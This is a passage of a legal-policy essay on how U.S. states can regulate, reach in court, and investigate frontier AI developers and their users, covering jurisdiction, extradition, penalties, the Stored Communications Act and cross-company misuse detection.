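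The developer could also ask a court to strike down one of the laws under the *Pike* balancing test. The Ninth Circuit has said that even a law that does not discriminate can impose a substantial burden through "inconsistent regulation of activities that are inherently national". Two laws that together make it impossible to serve Ohio would fit that description better than most. But in *Flynt* the judges also quoted an observation that the Supreme Court had not invalidated a law under *Pike* in more than 30 years. The test also does not establish which state should give way, since Ohio could argue that it was protecting people in Ohio, and California that it was regulating a company in California.

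Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that friction between governments is not necessarily a defect, because it often reflects a legitimate disagreement about what a good outcome would be. Ohio and California disagree in this way, since Ohio is concerned about privacy and California fears attacks. But the legitimacy of their disagreement does little to help a company under contradictory orders. Congress could resolve the conflict by deciding what monitoring to allow or require nationwide.

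A foreign ban on monitoring would be harder to deal with, because an American court could refuse to enforce California's order but could not excuse the developer from the foreign law. *Skiriotes* does not support California here, since even the federal power it describes applies only where the rights of other nations are not infringed. California could write an exception for countries that forbid monitoring, but attackers would then have a reason to open accounts from those countries or pretend they had.

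### Moving the company or its work

A developer that dislikes California's rules can move, but it may have to move more than its headquarters to avoid them. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto, California, to Austin, Texas, in December 2021. In February 2023 it announced that it would put its global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Although Tesla's corporate headquarters had left California, the state could still regulate the engineers' work there.

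In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition blocked the company's planned restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that he would not oppose the restructuring and that the company had committed to staying in the state. The dispute was about charitable assets and corporate control rather than frontier safety law, but it suggests that officials took the possibility of a move seriously.

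The effect of a move depends on what moves:

- *The headquarters.* California loses arguments based on residence, which *Sam Francis* had already weakened. It keeps its power over teams that stay.
- *The safety and monitoring teams.* California loses most of its claim that failures of monitoring happen within the state. It could still make monitoring a condition of selling to Californians, but extending that condition to users in Ohio would raise the problems that other states already face.
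- *The servers.* Running the model in Oregon would matter if California's law covered models "operating" in the state. It would matter much less if the law covered decisions that managers make in San Francisco.

Leaving California is harder for a developer than moving a sale from Los Angeles to New York is for an art collector, because the developer would have to persuade hundreds of specialists to relocate or recruit new ones. This gives California considerable room to regulate before leaving becomes attractive, but it also makes the rest of the country dependent on one state's legislature. California collects taxes from developers and may not want them to leave, while much of the harm from weak rules could fall on people in states such as Ohio or Texas.

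### Publishing the weights

California loses much more control when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers. The man in Ohio would not need an account, so the developer would have no requests to screen and no access to revoke. A duty to monitor every user would amount to a ban on publication, because the developer could not comply with it after releasing the weights.

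The state's opportunity comes before release. If staff in San Francisco test the model and upload the weights, California can argue that the tests and the release are conduct within its borders, just as the false statements in *Diamond* were. It could require the developer to check, before the upload, whether the model helps with weapons or whether a user can easily remove its safeguards. The developer would probably object that publication is speech. It could also object that California was deciding what people everywhere may download. That objection would be stronger than it is for an online service, because the developer could not offer a different version in each state.

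After a developer publishes a model, other people can modify it and post their own copies, and California's power over the original developer does not extend to them. In *Pavlovich v. Superior Court (DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc.)* (2002), an industry group sued a man in Texas for posting software that defeated the encryption on DVDs. The California Supreme Court held that the posting alone did not give the state's courts power over him, although the group argued that he should have known it could harm industries with a strong presence in California. A Texan who removed a California model's safeguards and posted the result could make the same defence, and ordering the original developer to withdraw its model would not remove his copy.

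## Whether a state's courts can reach distant developers and users

The Texan in the DVD case won because California's courts had no power over him, so the judges never had to decide whether his posting broke California law. A state with a valid AI law could lose a case in the same way. Its courts need personal jurisdiction, or power over the particular defendant, before they can order that defendant to pay a penalty or change a product. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee limits that power.

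Injured people can often choose among several states' courts, but an attorney general seeking a civil penalty usually has to sue in their own state, because courts in one state rarely enforce another state's penal laws. New York will probably have to bring its RAISE Act cases in New York, mostly against companies based in California.

### General and specific jurisdiction

In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), a terrorism case, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the two kinds of personal jurisdiction. One is general jurisdiction, which lets a state's courts hear any claim against a defendant that is "at home" there, even a claim about events elsewhere. A company is normally at home in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. The people hurt in the Texas water-plant attack could therefore sue the California developer in California.

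Specific jurisdiction covers companies with weaker ties to a state, but only for claims connected with those ties. A court first checks that the state's own law allows the case. California lets its courts go as far as the Constitution permits, while New York's statute lists the acts that count, such as transacting business in the state. The constitutional test then has three steps:

1. The defendant must have deliberately directed some activity at the state, for example by selling to people there.
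2. The claim must arise from that activity or relate to it.
3. It must be fair to make the defendant answer in that state, given the burden on the defendant and the interests of the state and the person suing.

The leading modern case on the second step came from two car accidents. A Montana woman died in a Ford Explorer, and a Minnesota man suffered a brain injury in a Ford Crown Victoria. Ford had first sold both cars in other states, and later owners brought them to Montana and Minnesota. Ford argued that its conduct in those two states had not caused the accidents. All eight participating justices ruled against it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states, and the majority thought these activities were closely enough related to the claims.

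*Ford* helps states that regulate AI, because a developer cannot escape a lawsuit just by showing that it sold the account in question somewhere else. But the case was about cars, and as Freshfields (2021) noted, the justices declined to "consider internet transactions, which may raise doctrinal questions of their own".

### Consent by registering to do business

A company can also consent to a court's power. Robert Mallory, who lived in Virginia, sued the Norfolk Southern railway in Pennsylvania over carcinogens he said he had been exposed to at work in Ohio and Virginia. His claim had nothing to do with Pennsylvania. But under Pennsylvania law, an out-of-state company that registers to do business there accepts general jurisdiction in the state's courts.

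The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that this arrangement does not violate due process. The majority relied on a 1917 decision about an insurance company, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but doubted that the Constitution as a whole allows such laws. In his opinion in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern R. Co.* (2023), he called the dormant Commerce Clause the "most appropriate home" for the objection that a state has no real connection with a lawsuit.

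The ruling may also be narrower than the vote suggests. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Amicus Briefs Urge Supreme Court To Revisit State Consent-By-Registration Statutes* points out that Alito described a large company with substantial operations in the state. The foundation opposes consent-by-registration laws, but it is right that the case did not settle what happens to a company that registers in a state and does little else there.

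The Court has twice declined to consider the Commerce Clause question. In May 2026 it refused to hear a Minnesota case in which an Iowan sued over an injury in South Dakota (Washington Legal Foundation's *BNSF v. Lynn* (2026)). In October it refused to hear Norfolk Southern's second appeal (Washington Legal Foundation's *Norfolk Southern v. Mallory* (2026)). Refusing to hear a case sets no precedent, so the laws remain in force and open to challenge.

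Few states treat business registration as consent to general jurisdiction. New York's highest court held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that ordinary business registration there is not such consent. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to file a separate disclosure statement, and New York's legislators could attach a consent clause to it. The clause would add little in cases about the act, because a developer that sells models in New York already has contacts with the state related to those claims. Consent matters more when a lawsuit has no other link to the state.

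### Online services and *Briskin*

The first step has been the hardest to apply to online businesses, because a website looks the same everywhere and its owner can say that it didn't direct anything at a particular state.

Brandon Briskin was in California when he used his phone to buy clothes from a California retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company, processed the payment. Briskin alleged that it also put tracking software on his phone and used the data to build a profile of him. A trial judge and then three appeals judges ruled that California's courts had no jurisdiction over the company, largely because Shopify treated Californians like everyone else.

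A larger Ninth Circuit panel reversed that result in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* reports that the judges found that Shopify had aimed its conduct at California, that the claims arose from that conduct, and that defending the case there was fair. An online platform can meet the first of these requirements even if it "cultivates a 'nationwide audience for commercial gain'", according to the passage quoted in Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction*. Its contacts with the state must still be its own choice, not random or isolated.

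The judges reasoned that the old rule rewarded companies for operating everywhere, since a business that treated all fifty states alike had singled out none of them. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025) criticizes the decision and lists three earlier cases it overruled. The ruling's breadth is a fair concern for a small website with one visitor in California, but less of one for a frontier developer with thousands of paying customers there.

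*Briskin* binds federal courts in nine western states. Judges in New York, Illinois and Texas can follow it or not.

### Four kinds of developer

A developer that sells subscriptions in a state is the easiest defendant to reach. A company with subscribers in Texas, for example, takes their money and usually knows their billing addresses. If Texas sued the company for lying to those customers about its safety tests, all three steps would favour the state.

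The water-plant victims would have a harder case against the same company in a Texas court. They could cite *Ford*, because the developer sells the same model in Texas and the injuries happened there. But the people in *Ford* were using the cars in their own states, whereas the attacker used the model in Ohio. The developer would argue that its Texas subscriptions had nothing to do with the attack. The victims might still win, because *Ford* did not require a causal link, but no Supreme Court decision quite covers their situation.

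If the developer has no Texas customers, and Texans use its model only inside an Ohio software firm's product, the developer's best precedent against jurisdiction in Texas is *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011). A British company sold metal-cutting machines through an Ohio distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts lacked jurisdiction over the manufacturer, although the six justices who reached that result did not agree on the reasoning.

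The Texans would point out that Shopify also dealt with customers through another company's online store. But Shopify allegedly put software directly on Briskin's phone and knew the phone was in California. An AI developer may receive requests only from the Ohio firm's servers and never learn where the users are. Its argument against Texas jurisdiction would be weaker if it had helped the firm win a contract with a Texas hospital, or if its records showed steady use from Texas.

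A developer that only publishes weights has a better defence. Someone in Texas can download the file without an account, and the developer may have no later contact with that person. The developer could cite the DVD case, where foreseeable harm in the state was not enough for jurisdiction. A plaintiff could use *Briskin* to argue that a company which publishes weights for profit has chosen a national audience. But in that case Shopify's alleged conduct continued on the customer's device, while a developer does nothing on a Texan's computer after the download. If the company also sells a hosted version of the same model in Texas, a court could use *Ford* to connect the claim with those sales.

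The same three steps apply to a foreign developer as to a domestic one, and having no American office does not protect it if it sells to people in the state. The second developer in the water-plant example is much harder for Texas to reach. Its only known American customer is the man in Ohio, so Ohio's courts have a stronger claim to jurisdiction over it than Texas's, even though everyone who was hurt lives in Texas. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that injury to a state's resident is not by itself a sufficient connection to that state. If the man disguised his location, the developer could argue that it had not knowingly dealt with Ohio either.

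### AI companies that have contested jurisdiction

The clearest recent ruling on jurisdiction over an AI company came in a copyright case. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity, a San Francisco company that runs an AI search engine, in federal court in New York. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc.* (2025) lists the evidence of Perplexity's ties to the state, including an office and staff in New York, advertising in Times Square, and a web page inviting users to "Discover New York with Perplexity". Perplexity argued that none of this had enough to do with the publishers' claims. In August 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case. Because Perplexity had so much physical presence in New York, the ruling offers little guidance on developers that operate entirely online.

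Lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, have raised disputes over whether state ties to the company give courts power over its two founders. In Texas, two families argued that the founders so dominated the company that Texas courts had power over them "just like the company itself" (Mealey's, *Character.AI Founders, Families, Debate Jurisdiction In Chatbot Suit*, 2025). In a Florida case over similar chatbots, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) granted the defendants' motions to dismiss only in part in May. Three months later, the founders were still arguing that they had no connection with Florida (Mealey's, *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit*, 2025). A state that wants to penalize executives personally should expect the same argument, because a company's contacts with a state do not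 automatically count as its managers' contacts.

A social media case is closer to what a state would face in enforcing a frontier AI law. Kentucky sued TikTok for civil penalties and an injunction, and TikTok argued that the state's courts lacked jurisdiction over it. A Kentucky Circuit Court refused to dismiss the case. Because TikTok had users throughout Kentucky, as the largest AI developers now have in every state, the ruling is no guide to whether a state's courts can reach a developer that releases open weights or one whose model is inside another firm's product.

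### Federal courts and foreign developers

Congress can give federal courts power over defendants that no state court could reach. The case that established this arose from attacks in Israel that injured and killed Americans. Victims and their families sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority in New York, and in 2015 a jury awarded them $218.5 million, which the law tripled to $655.5 million. An appeals court threw out the award because the attacks were not connected with New York or aimed at the United States.

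Congress then passed a law that named both organizations. The law treated them as consenting to the jurisdiction of American courts in terrorism cases if they made certain payments to attackers or their families, or carried out certain activities in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Fuld*.

The reasoning depends on which part of the Constitution applies. The Fourteenth Amendment limits state courts both to treat defendants fairly and to stop one state from intruding on another. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause, which limits the federal government, has almost identical wording. But federal courts do not intrude on a state's authority when they hear cases under federal law, so the justices refused to apply the minimum-contacts test to those cases. According to Jenner & Block's *US Supreme Court Opens the Door to More Flexible Personal Jurisdiction Test*, most appeals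 courts had long assumed that the two amendments required the same test.

Suppose Congress required every company that offers a frontier model to Americans to test whether the model gives help with weapons, and let federal courts hear cases against foreign violators. The court would then consider a foreign developer's relationship with the United States as a whole, so the developer could no longer object that it had too few customers in Texas or Ohio.

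*Fuld* has a limited effect on foreign companies with many American customers, because a federal procedural rule already lets courts add up a defendant's contacts across the country when the claim arises under federal law and no single state's courts have jurisdiction. The decision matters most for a developer with only slight contacts with the United States, perhaps one that published weights abroad or served a few Americans by accident. Texas would not get the same advantage by bringing a claim under Texas law in federal court, because federal courts ordinarily follow the limits on the state's own courts in such cases.

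It is also unclear how far Congress can extend jurisdiction over foreign defendants. The law in *Fuld* covered two named organizations and one kind of lawsuit. The justices gave weight to the political branches' judgment about terrorism and contrasted those defendants with "just any run-of-the-mill private defendant". A statute covering all foreign AI developers would be much broader. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no limit here, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Fuld v. PLO* notes that no other justice joined them. In the post's view, the majority's approach resembles the original minimum-contacts test without its later refinements.

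Lower courts have not treated *Fuld* as removing every limit on jurisdiction. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed racketeering claims against three companies in a dispute between foreign parties about events abroad. An AI statute would be safer if it required some link with the United States, such as American users or victims.

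The blog also objects to the Supreme Court's statement that the Constitution gives extraterritorial authority to the federal government "and it alone". The objection is sound because the Court had upheld Florida's power at sea in *Skiriotes*, a case about sponge diving. But the error does not affect the main holding, and no state can use *Skiriotes* to bring a foreign developer into its courts.

### Bringing a user to trial

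Criminal courts ask whether the state has power to punish the act, and they normally need the defendant in the courtroom. They do not use the minimum-contacts test.

*Strassheim v. Daily* is the main authority on both points. Michigan charged Daily, a Chicago man, with helping to bribe a prison warden so that the state would accept used machinery and pay for it as new. The Court's rule on acts committed elsewhere requires that the person meant to cause harm in the state and did. The Ohio man who planned the attack on Texas meets that requirement, but a person who carelessly publishes a dangerous model does not clearly meet it, because he may have intended no harm to Texas.

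Texas would then have to get its defendant from Ohio. The Constitution requires a state to hand over a person who flees from another state's justice, and since *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987) federal courts have been able to order a reluctant governor to comply. But that duty does not cover a man who has never been to Texas, because he has not fled from it. In *Strassheim*, Daily counted as a fugitive because he had taken a material step in the scheme while in Michigan. The Ohio man would also be a fugitive if he had visited Texas to photograph the plants.

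If he stayed in Ohio, Texas would rely on the Uniform Criminal Extradition Act, which Ohio and most other states have adopted. The act allows but does not require a governor to surrender someone whose acts in one state intentionally resulted in a crime in another. Ohio's governor would almost certainly agree after a mass poisoning. A governor is less likely to agree when the two states disagree about whether the conduct should be a crime. In 2025 New York's governor refused to extradite a doctor to Louisiana, which had charged her over abortion pills prescribed to a patient there. If Texas made it a crime to publish a model's weights, California's governor could likewise refuse to surrender an engineer.

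Texas would need the federal government's help to extradite the accomplice abroad. Extradition generally depends on treaties, which the Constitution forbids states to make. A Texas prosecutor would send the request to the U.S. Justice Department, and the State Department would present it to the foreign government. Either department could decline to pass it on. The foreign government could also refuse, for example because it does not extradite its own citizens or because what the accomplice did is not a crime there. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, so even federal prosecutors probably could not reach an accomplice in either country.

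### Collecting a penalty

Private damages awards are easy to enforce across state lines. If the Texas victims won a judgment in a Texas court that had jurisdiction, they could collect from the developer's property in California under the Full Faith and Credit Clause, and the California court could not reconsider who was right.

A penalty owed to a state is different, because courts do not carry out another state's penal laws. In the 1880s Wisconsin won a judgment against a Louisiana insurance company that had failed to file information with Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. The Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect it in *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888), citing this rule. Four years later, in *Huntington v. Attrill*, the Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it is meant to punish an offence against the public rather than to compensate someone for an injury.

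A state's courts may refuse to enforce another state's penalty even if it is labeled "civil." In 2011 Nevada's highest court refused to enforce a judgment that the city of Oakland, California, had won against a billboard company. The judgment was partly for civil penalties, and the court considered it penal. New York's penalties under the RAISE Act, including the daily one for failing to register, would be vulnerable to the same objection. In *Milwaukee County v. M.E. White Co.* (1935), the Supreme Court required states to enforce one another's tax judgments. A state could argue that penalties deserve the same treatment, but that argument has not yet displaced the older rule that states need not enforce one another's penal judgments.

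A judgment is even harder to collect when the states involved disagree over policy. In the same year that Louisiana requested a New York doctor's extradition, a Texas court ordered the doctor to pay more than $100,000 in penalties. A county clerk in New York refused to file the judgment.

New York's safest course is to enforce its own courts' judgments within the state. It could seize a developer's bank accounts and office equipment there, or collect the money that New York customers owe the company. A large developer that wants to keep selling in New York would probably pay before the state took these steps. But New York could collect nothing this way from a company that posted its model weights from Oregon and has no customers or property in New York.

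Collecting abroad is harder, because foreign courts also generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and no treaty obliges them to enforce New York's. They would generally refuse to enforce a federal penalty too. Under *Fuld*, a federal court might be able to fine the foreign developer in the water-plant example, but the fine could go unpaid if the company keeps all its money abroad.

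## Detecting misuse across companies and state lines

A state can have full power over a company and still not know what the company's customers are doing. In the water-plant example, the earliest evidence of the attack is in the Ohio man's conversations with a California developer's model. Texas officials cannot ask for those conversations until they have a reason to suspect they exist. No frontier law requires the developer to report him, so its staff decide whether the police hear about him in time.

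### From an automated flag to a call to the police

Large developers run software that scans conversations for signs of serious misuse and flags some conversations for a person to read. A flag proves little, because an engineer who protects water plants asks many of the same questions as someone who wants to attack one. A reviewer therefore reads the flagged conversation together with others from the same account. The company may also compare account records to find the person's other accounts. If the reviewers find a violation, the company can ban the accounts. Telling the police is a separate decision, and it matters more when the person could carry out the plan without the model.

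OpenAI's handling of one account in Canada shows how these steps can fail. In June 2025, its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account used by Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered banning the account and referring it to the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but it learned that she had opened a second account only after her name became public.

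Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, alleging that its safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that its chief global affairs officer, whom the plaintiffs blame, took part in the original decision. No court has tested these claims. But DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its current criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

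State or national borders did not cause this failure, because one company had the main warning signs and could have called the police. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that, according to the province's complaint, OpenAI had the user's name, email address and approximate location for both accounts. A federal law would have helped only if it had required OpenAI to report at a lower threshold than its own.

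In a Florida case in September 2026, a woman wrote to Anthropic's model, Claude, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her for making a written threat. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that some laws against threats are written for threats that reach another person. Words typed only to a chatbot may not qualify, so reporting a user could prevent an attack without leading to a conviction.

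Cheon and colleagues also compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to people's lives or physical safety, and only OpenAI said that people make the decision. No company published the specific facts that determine whether it makes a referral. The study covers only public documents, so a company with vague ones may still have careful internal rules. But a state official reading them could not predict when any of the six companies would make a referral.

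### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The main federal law on this information is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications to disclose their contents, and it sets out what the government needs in order to demand them. State police and state courts can use these procedures as well as federal ones. The act distinguishes three kinds of information:

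- *Contents* are what the user typed and, presumably, what the model answered. Police generally need a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause.
- *Other account records* include detailed logs of activity. Police can get them with a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation.
- *Basic subscriber details* include a name, address, payment method, login times and network address. A subpoena is enough, and no judge has to approve it in advance.

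A company may also disclose information without a demand in some circumstances. The most important exception allows but does not require it to give contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Another exception covers contents that a company obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a developer that deliberately scans for misuse would struggle to call its discoveries inadvertent.

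These rules limit both what a company can disclose voluntarily and what a state can require it to disclose. Suppose Ohio ordered developers to send the police every conversation that mentions attacking infrastructure. Most of those conversations would not involve an emergency, so the federal act would forbid developers from disclosing them and would preempt Ohio's law. A state duty to report only genuine emergencies would be less likely to be preempted, because a developer could obey both laws.

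If the act covers chatbots, it applies to the water-plant case as follows:

| Step | Who holds the information | What the developer may disclose unasked | What a state can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Developer | Contents to police in an emergency or under another exception | Contents, by warrant, once police can specify an account |
| Human review | Developer | Same | Reviewers' notes, by subpoena or investigative demand, probably without quoted conversations |
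| Linking of accounts | Developer and payment companies | Account records to other companies; to police only under an exception | Basic details by subpoena, fuller logs by court order |
| Ban | Developer | Same as for linked accounts | Account records, by court order |
| Decision to refer | Developer | Contents and account records in an emergency | No referral under current frontier laws; internal records afterwards |
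| Identification of the person | Developer, internet provider, or a firm that resells the model | Identity to police in an emergency | Basic details, by a subpoena to each company |
| Comparison with other companies | Several developers, each with a part | Account records, but generally not conversations | Separate legal process for each company |

### Whether the act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the act for email and rented computing, and its protection depends on whether a company counts as an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service". In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies are at least one of these and possibly both. In her view, using a chatbot can count as communication even though no other person is involved, because courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications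 for more than 20 years, and those visitors are also exchanging data with a machine.

Federal investigators seem to agree, since Homeland Security agents cited the act when they applied for a warrant for an OpenAI user's data. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agents may just have copied the wording from an old email warrant. Lawyers on a panel that Perkins Coie summarized also thought the act probably covers many chatbots.

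The best counterargument comes from the act's text in the U.S. Code, which protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the company may access them solely for storage or processing. AI companies often use conversations to train their models unless the user opts out. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning against Snap and Meta, holding that the act did not protect the messages at issue because the companies could use them for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review that decision. A Lawfare critique of the ruling stresses that Congress defined the covered providers broadly so that the law would not go out of date. The critique is persuasive about Congress's aims, but the text still limits what companies may do with the contents if the act is to protect them.

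If the act applies, it would probably prevent the injured Texans from getting the conversations directly from the developer in a civil lawsuit, because it has no exception for civil subpoenas. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) predicts that courts will reach this result but found no reported decision directly on point. The Texans could still demand that the Ohio man hand over his own chat history. In April 2026, however, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI itself to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who accused him of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That order carries little weight on the disputed question of federal law because it was issued within days of the complaint.

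If the act does not cover chatbots, police may still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that no federal court appeared to have decided whether chatbot histories are an exception.

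The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine the following month in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain a few hours of a phone user's location data from a technology company (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The ruling is about location, but WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the Court's reasoning extends further, and a conversation with a chatbot can reveal far more than a few hours of someone's movements.

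Coverage by the act would therefore give users a clear right to a warrant, but it would also restrict what a developer worried about misuse could voluntarily tell the police or another company.

### Finding an unknown user

Police usually ask for what the owner of a named account wrote, but they can also ask who wrote a particular piece of text. In the Homeland Security case, a child exploitation suspect had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT exchanges, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents knew only his online username, so they used those exchanges to specify the account in the warrant.

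Texas police who found the text of an attack plan could try the same thing. Pfefferkorn worries that a company able to find one account from a prompt could also list everyone who typed something similar. That concern is serious for a common question about water pumps but much less so for an exact and unusual passage. The law is unsettled in both cases. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that a warrant to identify the phones near a crime scene was an unconstitutional general warrant. *Chatrie* sent the question of whether the warrant in that case was valid back to the Fourth Circuit.

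### State warrants and data held elsewhere

The Stored Communications Act accepts warrants from state courts, but it has no provision making a Texas warrant binding on a company in California. State legislatures have partly filled this gap. Texas lets its judges issue warrants for customer data stored in other states by companies that do business with Texans. California requires its corporations that provide electronic communication or remote computing services to obey another state's warrant as if a California court had issued it. Since 2022, it has made an exception for investigations of abortions that are lawful in California.

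California's rule may miss developers incorporated in Delaware, but this gap will rarely matter while companies cooperate. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to disclose conversations in response to a valid warrant "or equivalent". If a company refused, Texas could ask its own courts to hold the company in contempt, provided they have jurisdiction over it, or ask California police to obtain a local warrant. Crossing state lines adds delay and paperwork but seldom prevents investigators from getting the evidence.

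Foreign borders are a bigger obstacle. A 2018 amendment called the CLOUD Act does require a company under American jurisdiction to produce data it controls even if it stores the data abroad, so a warrant to the California developer would cover conversations on its servers in Ireland. But no American officer could make the foreign developer in the same example comply. Texas would normally ask the U.S. Justice Department to request the data under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which only the federal government can make. Foreign law may also forbid the disclosure. Congress acknowledged such conflicts in its findings for the 2018 amendment (U.S. Code, 2018) and chose international agreements to resolve them.

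Disclosure to foreign police can also depend on the federal government. The act's emergency exception for disclosing the contents of communications applies to a "governmental entity", which the act defines as an American federal, state or local agency. Read literally, the exception would not let a developer send an alarming conversation directly to police in another country, so going through the FBI would be safer.

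British Columbia has faced the same problem as Texas, but across a national border. OpenAI gave the shooter's chat logs to Canada's federal police after the attack but refused to give them to the provincial government. The province then sued in federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the victims' similar lawsuits tried in British Columbia, partly because a court there could more easily compel evidence. Yet the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because much of the evidence about the shooter's life is in the province and the company's own records are not. But a British Columbia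 court order may achieve little if the company can resist it.

### Demands from attorneys general

A state attorney general can investigate a company before suing it, usually with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand is well suited to obtaining a developer's own records, such as safety tests, monitoring policies and its reasons for not referring an account. It does not replace a warrant for users' conversations if the Stored Communications Act applies.

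Courts have recently made these demands easier to challenge. In 2023 Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog based in Washington, D.C., reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation and demanded the group's records. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the demand, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. The court also held that Paxton could be sued in Washington because he had the demand delivered there. An attorney general who sends a demand across state lines may therefore have to defend it in the recipient's home court.

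The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided unanimously on April 29, 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious pregnancy center for information about its donors. According to Jenner & Block, the Court held that the subpoena had already injured the center by deterring donors, even though no court had enforced it, so the center could go to federal court at once. The Court did not decide that the subpoena was unlawful. In June the center asked a federal judge to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

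King & Spalding calls the decision a "potentially powerful tool" for companies that receive such demands. An AI developer could use it to challenge a request for the names of everyone who discussed a political cause with its model. Challenging a request for the results of its biological weapons tests would be harder, because disclosing them would not deter anyone from speaking or joining a group. The decision would probably delay states, which would harm an inquiry into how a company monitors its users more than the response to an emergency, when police would seek a warrant or rely on voluntary disclosure.

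### Warning signs at several companies

Developers' own reports show that serious misuse crosses borders and sometimes involves more than one company's model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it named GTG-1002, which it attributed to the Chinese government, had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company spent ten days tracing the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its attribution. No U.S. state had to order Anthropic's response, and none could have arrested the attackers if they were in China.

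OpenAI's October 2025 threat report gives a better example of how hard it is to detect misuse across companies. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and it found that the users had also asked about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. OpenAI could not see what they then did with DeepSeek.

A company can miss a threat when the warning signs are spread across several companies. Suppose a man planning an attack produces ten warning signs, two at each of five companies, and each company investigates a user only after four signs. No company would investigate him, but any two that compared their records would find enough signs to start an investigation.

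Comparing records also affects innocent people. Suppose 10,000 legitimate security specialists use all five companies' models, and each randomly produces an average of half a warning sign per company. If each company separately investigates anyone with four or more signs, about 87 of the specialists will be investigated. If the companies add up their signs and keep the threshold at four, they will investigate about 2,400. If they raise the combined threshold to ten, they will investigate only about three and still catch the attacker.

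The last result is too good to expect in practice. Real warning signs are not random, and someone who tests water systems for a living will produce them at every company he uses. The companies would also have to establish that five accounts belong to one person, which is harder than counting warning signs. Still, the arithmetic shows that companies can pool information without causing more false alarms if they raise the threshold when they do.

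### Two existing federal reporting systems

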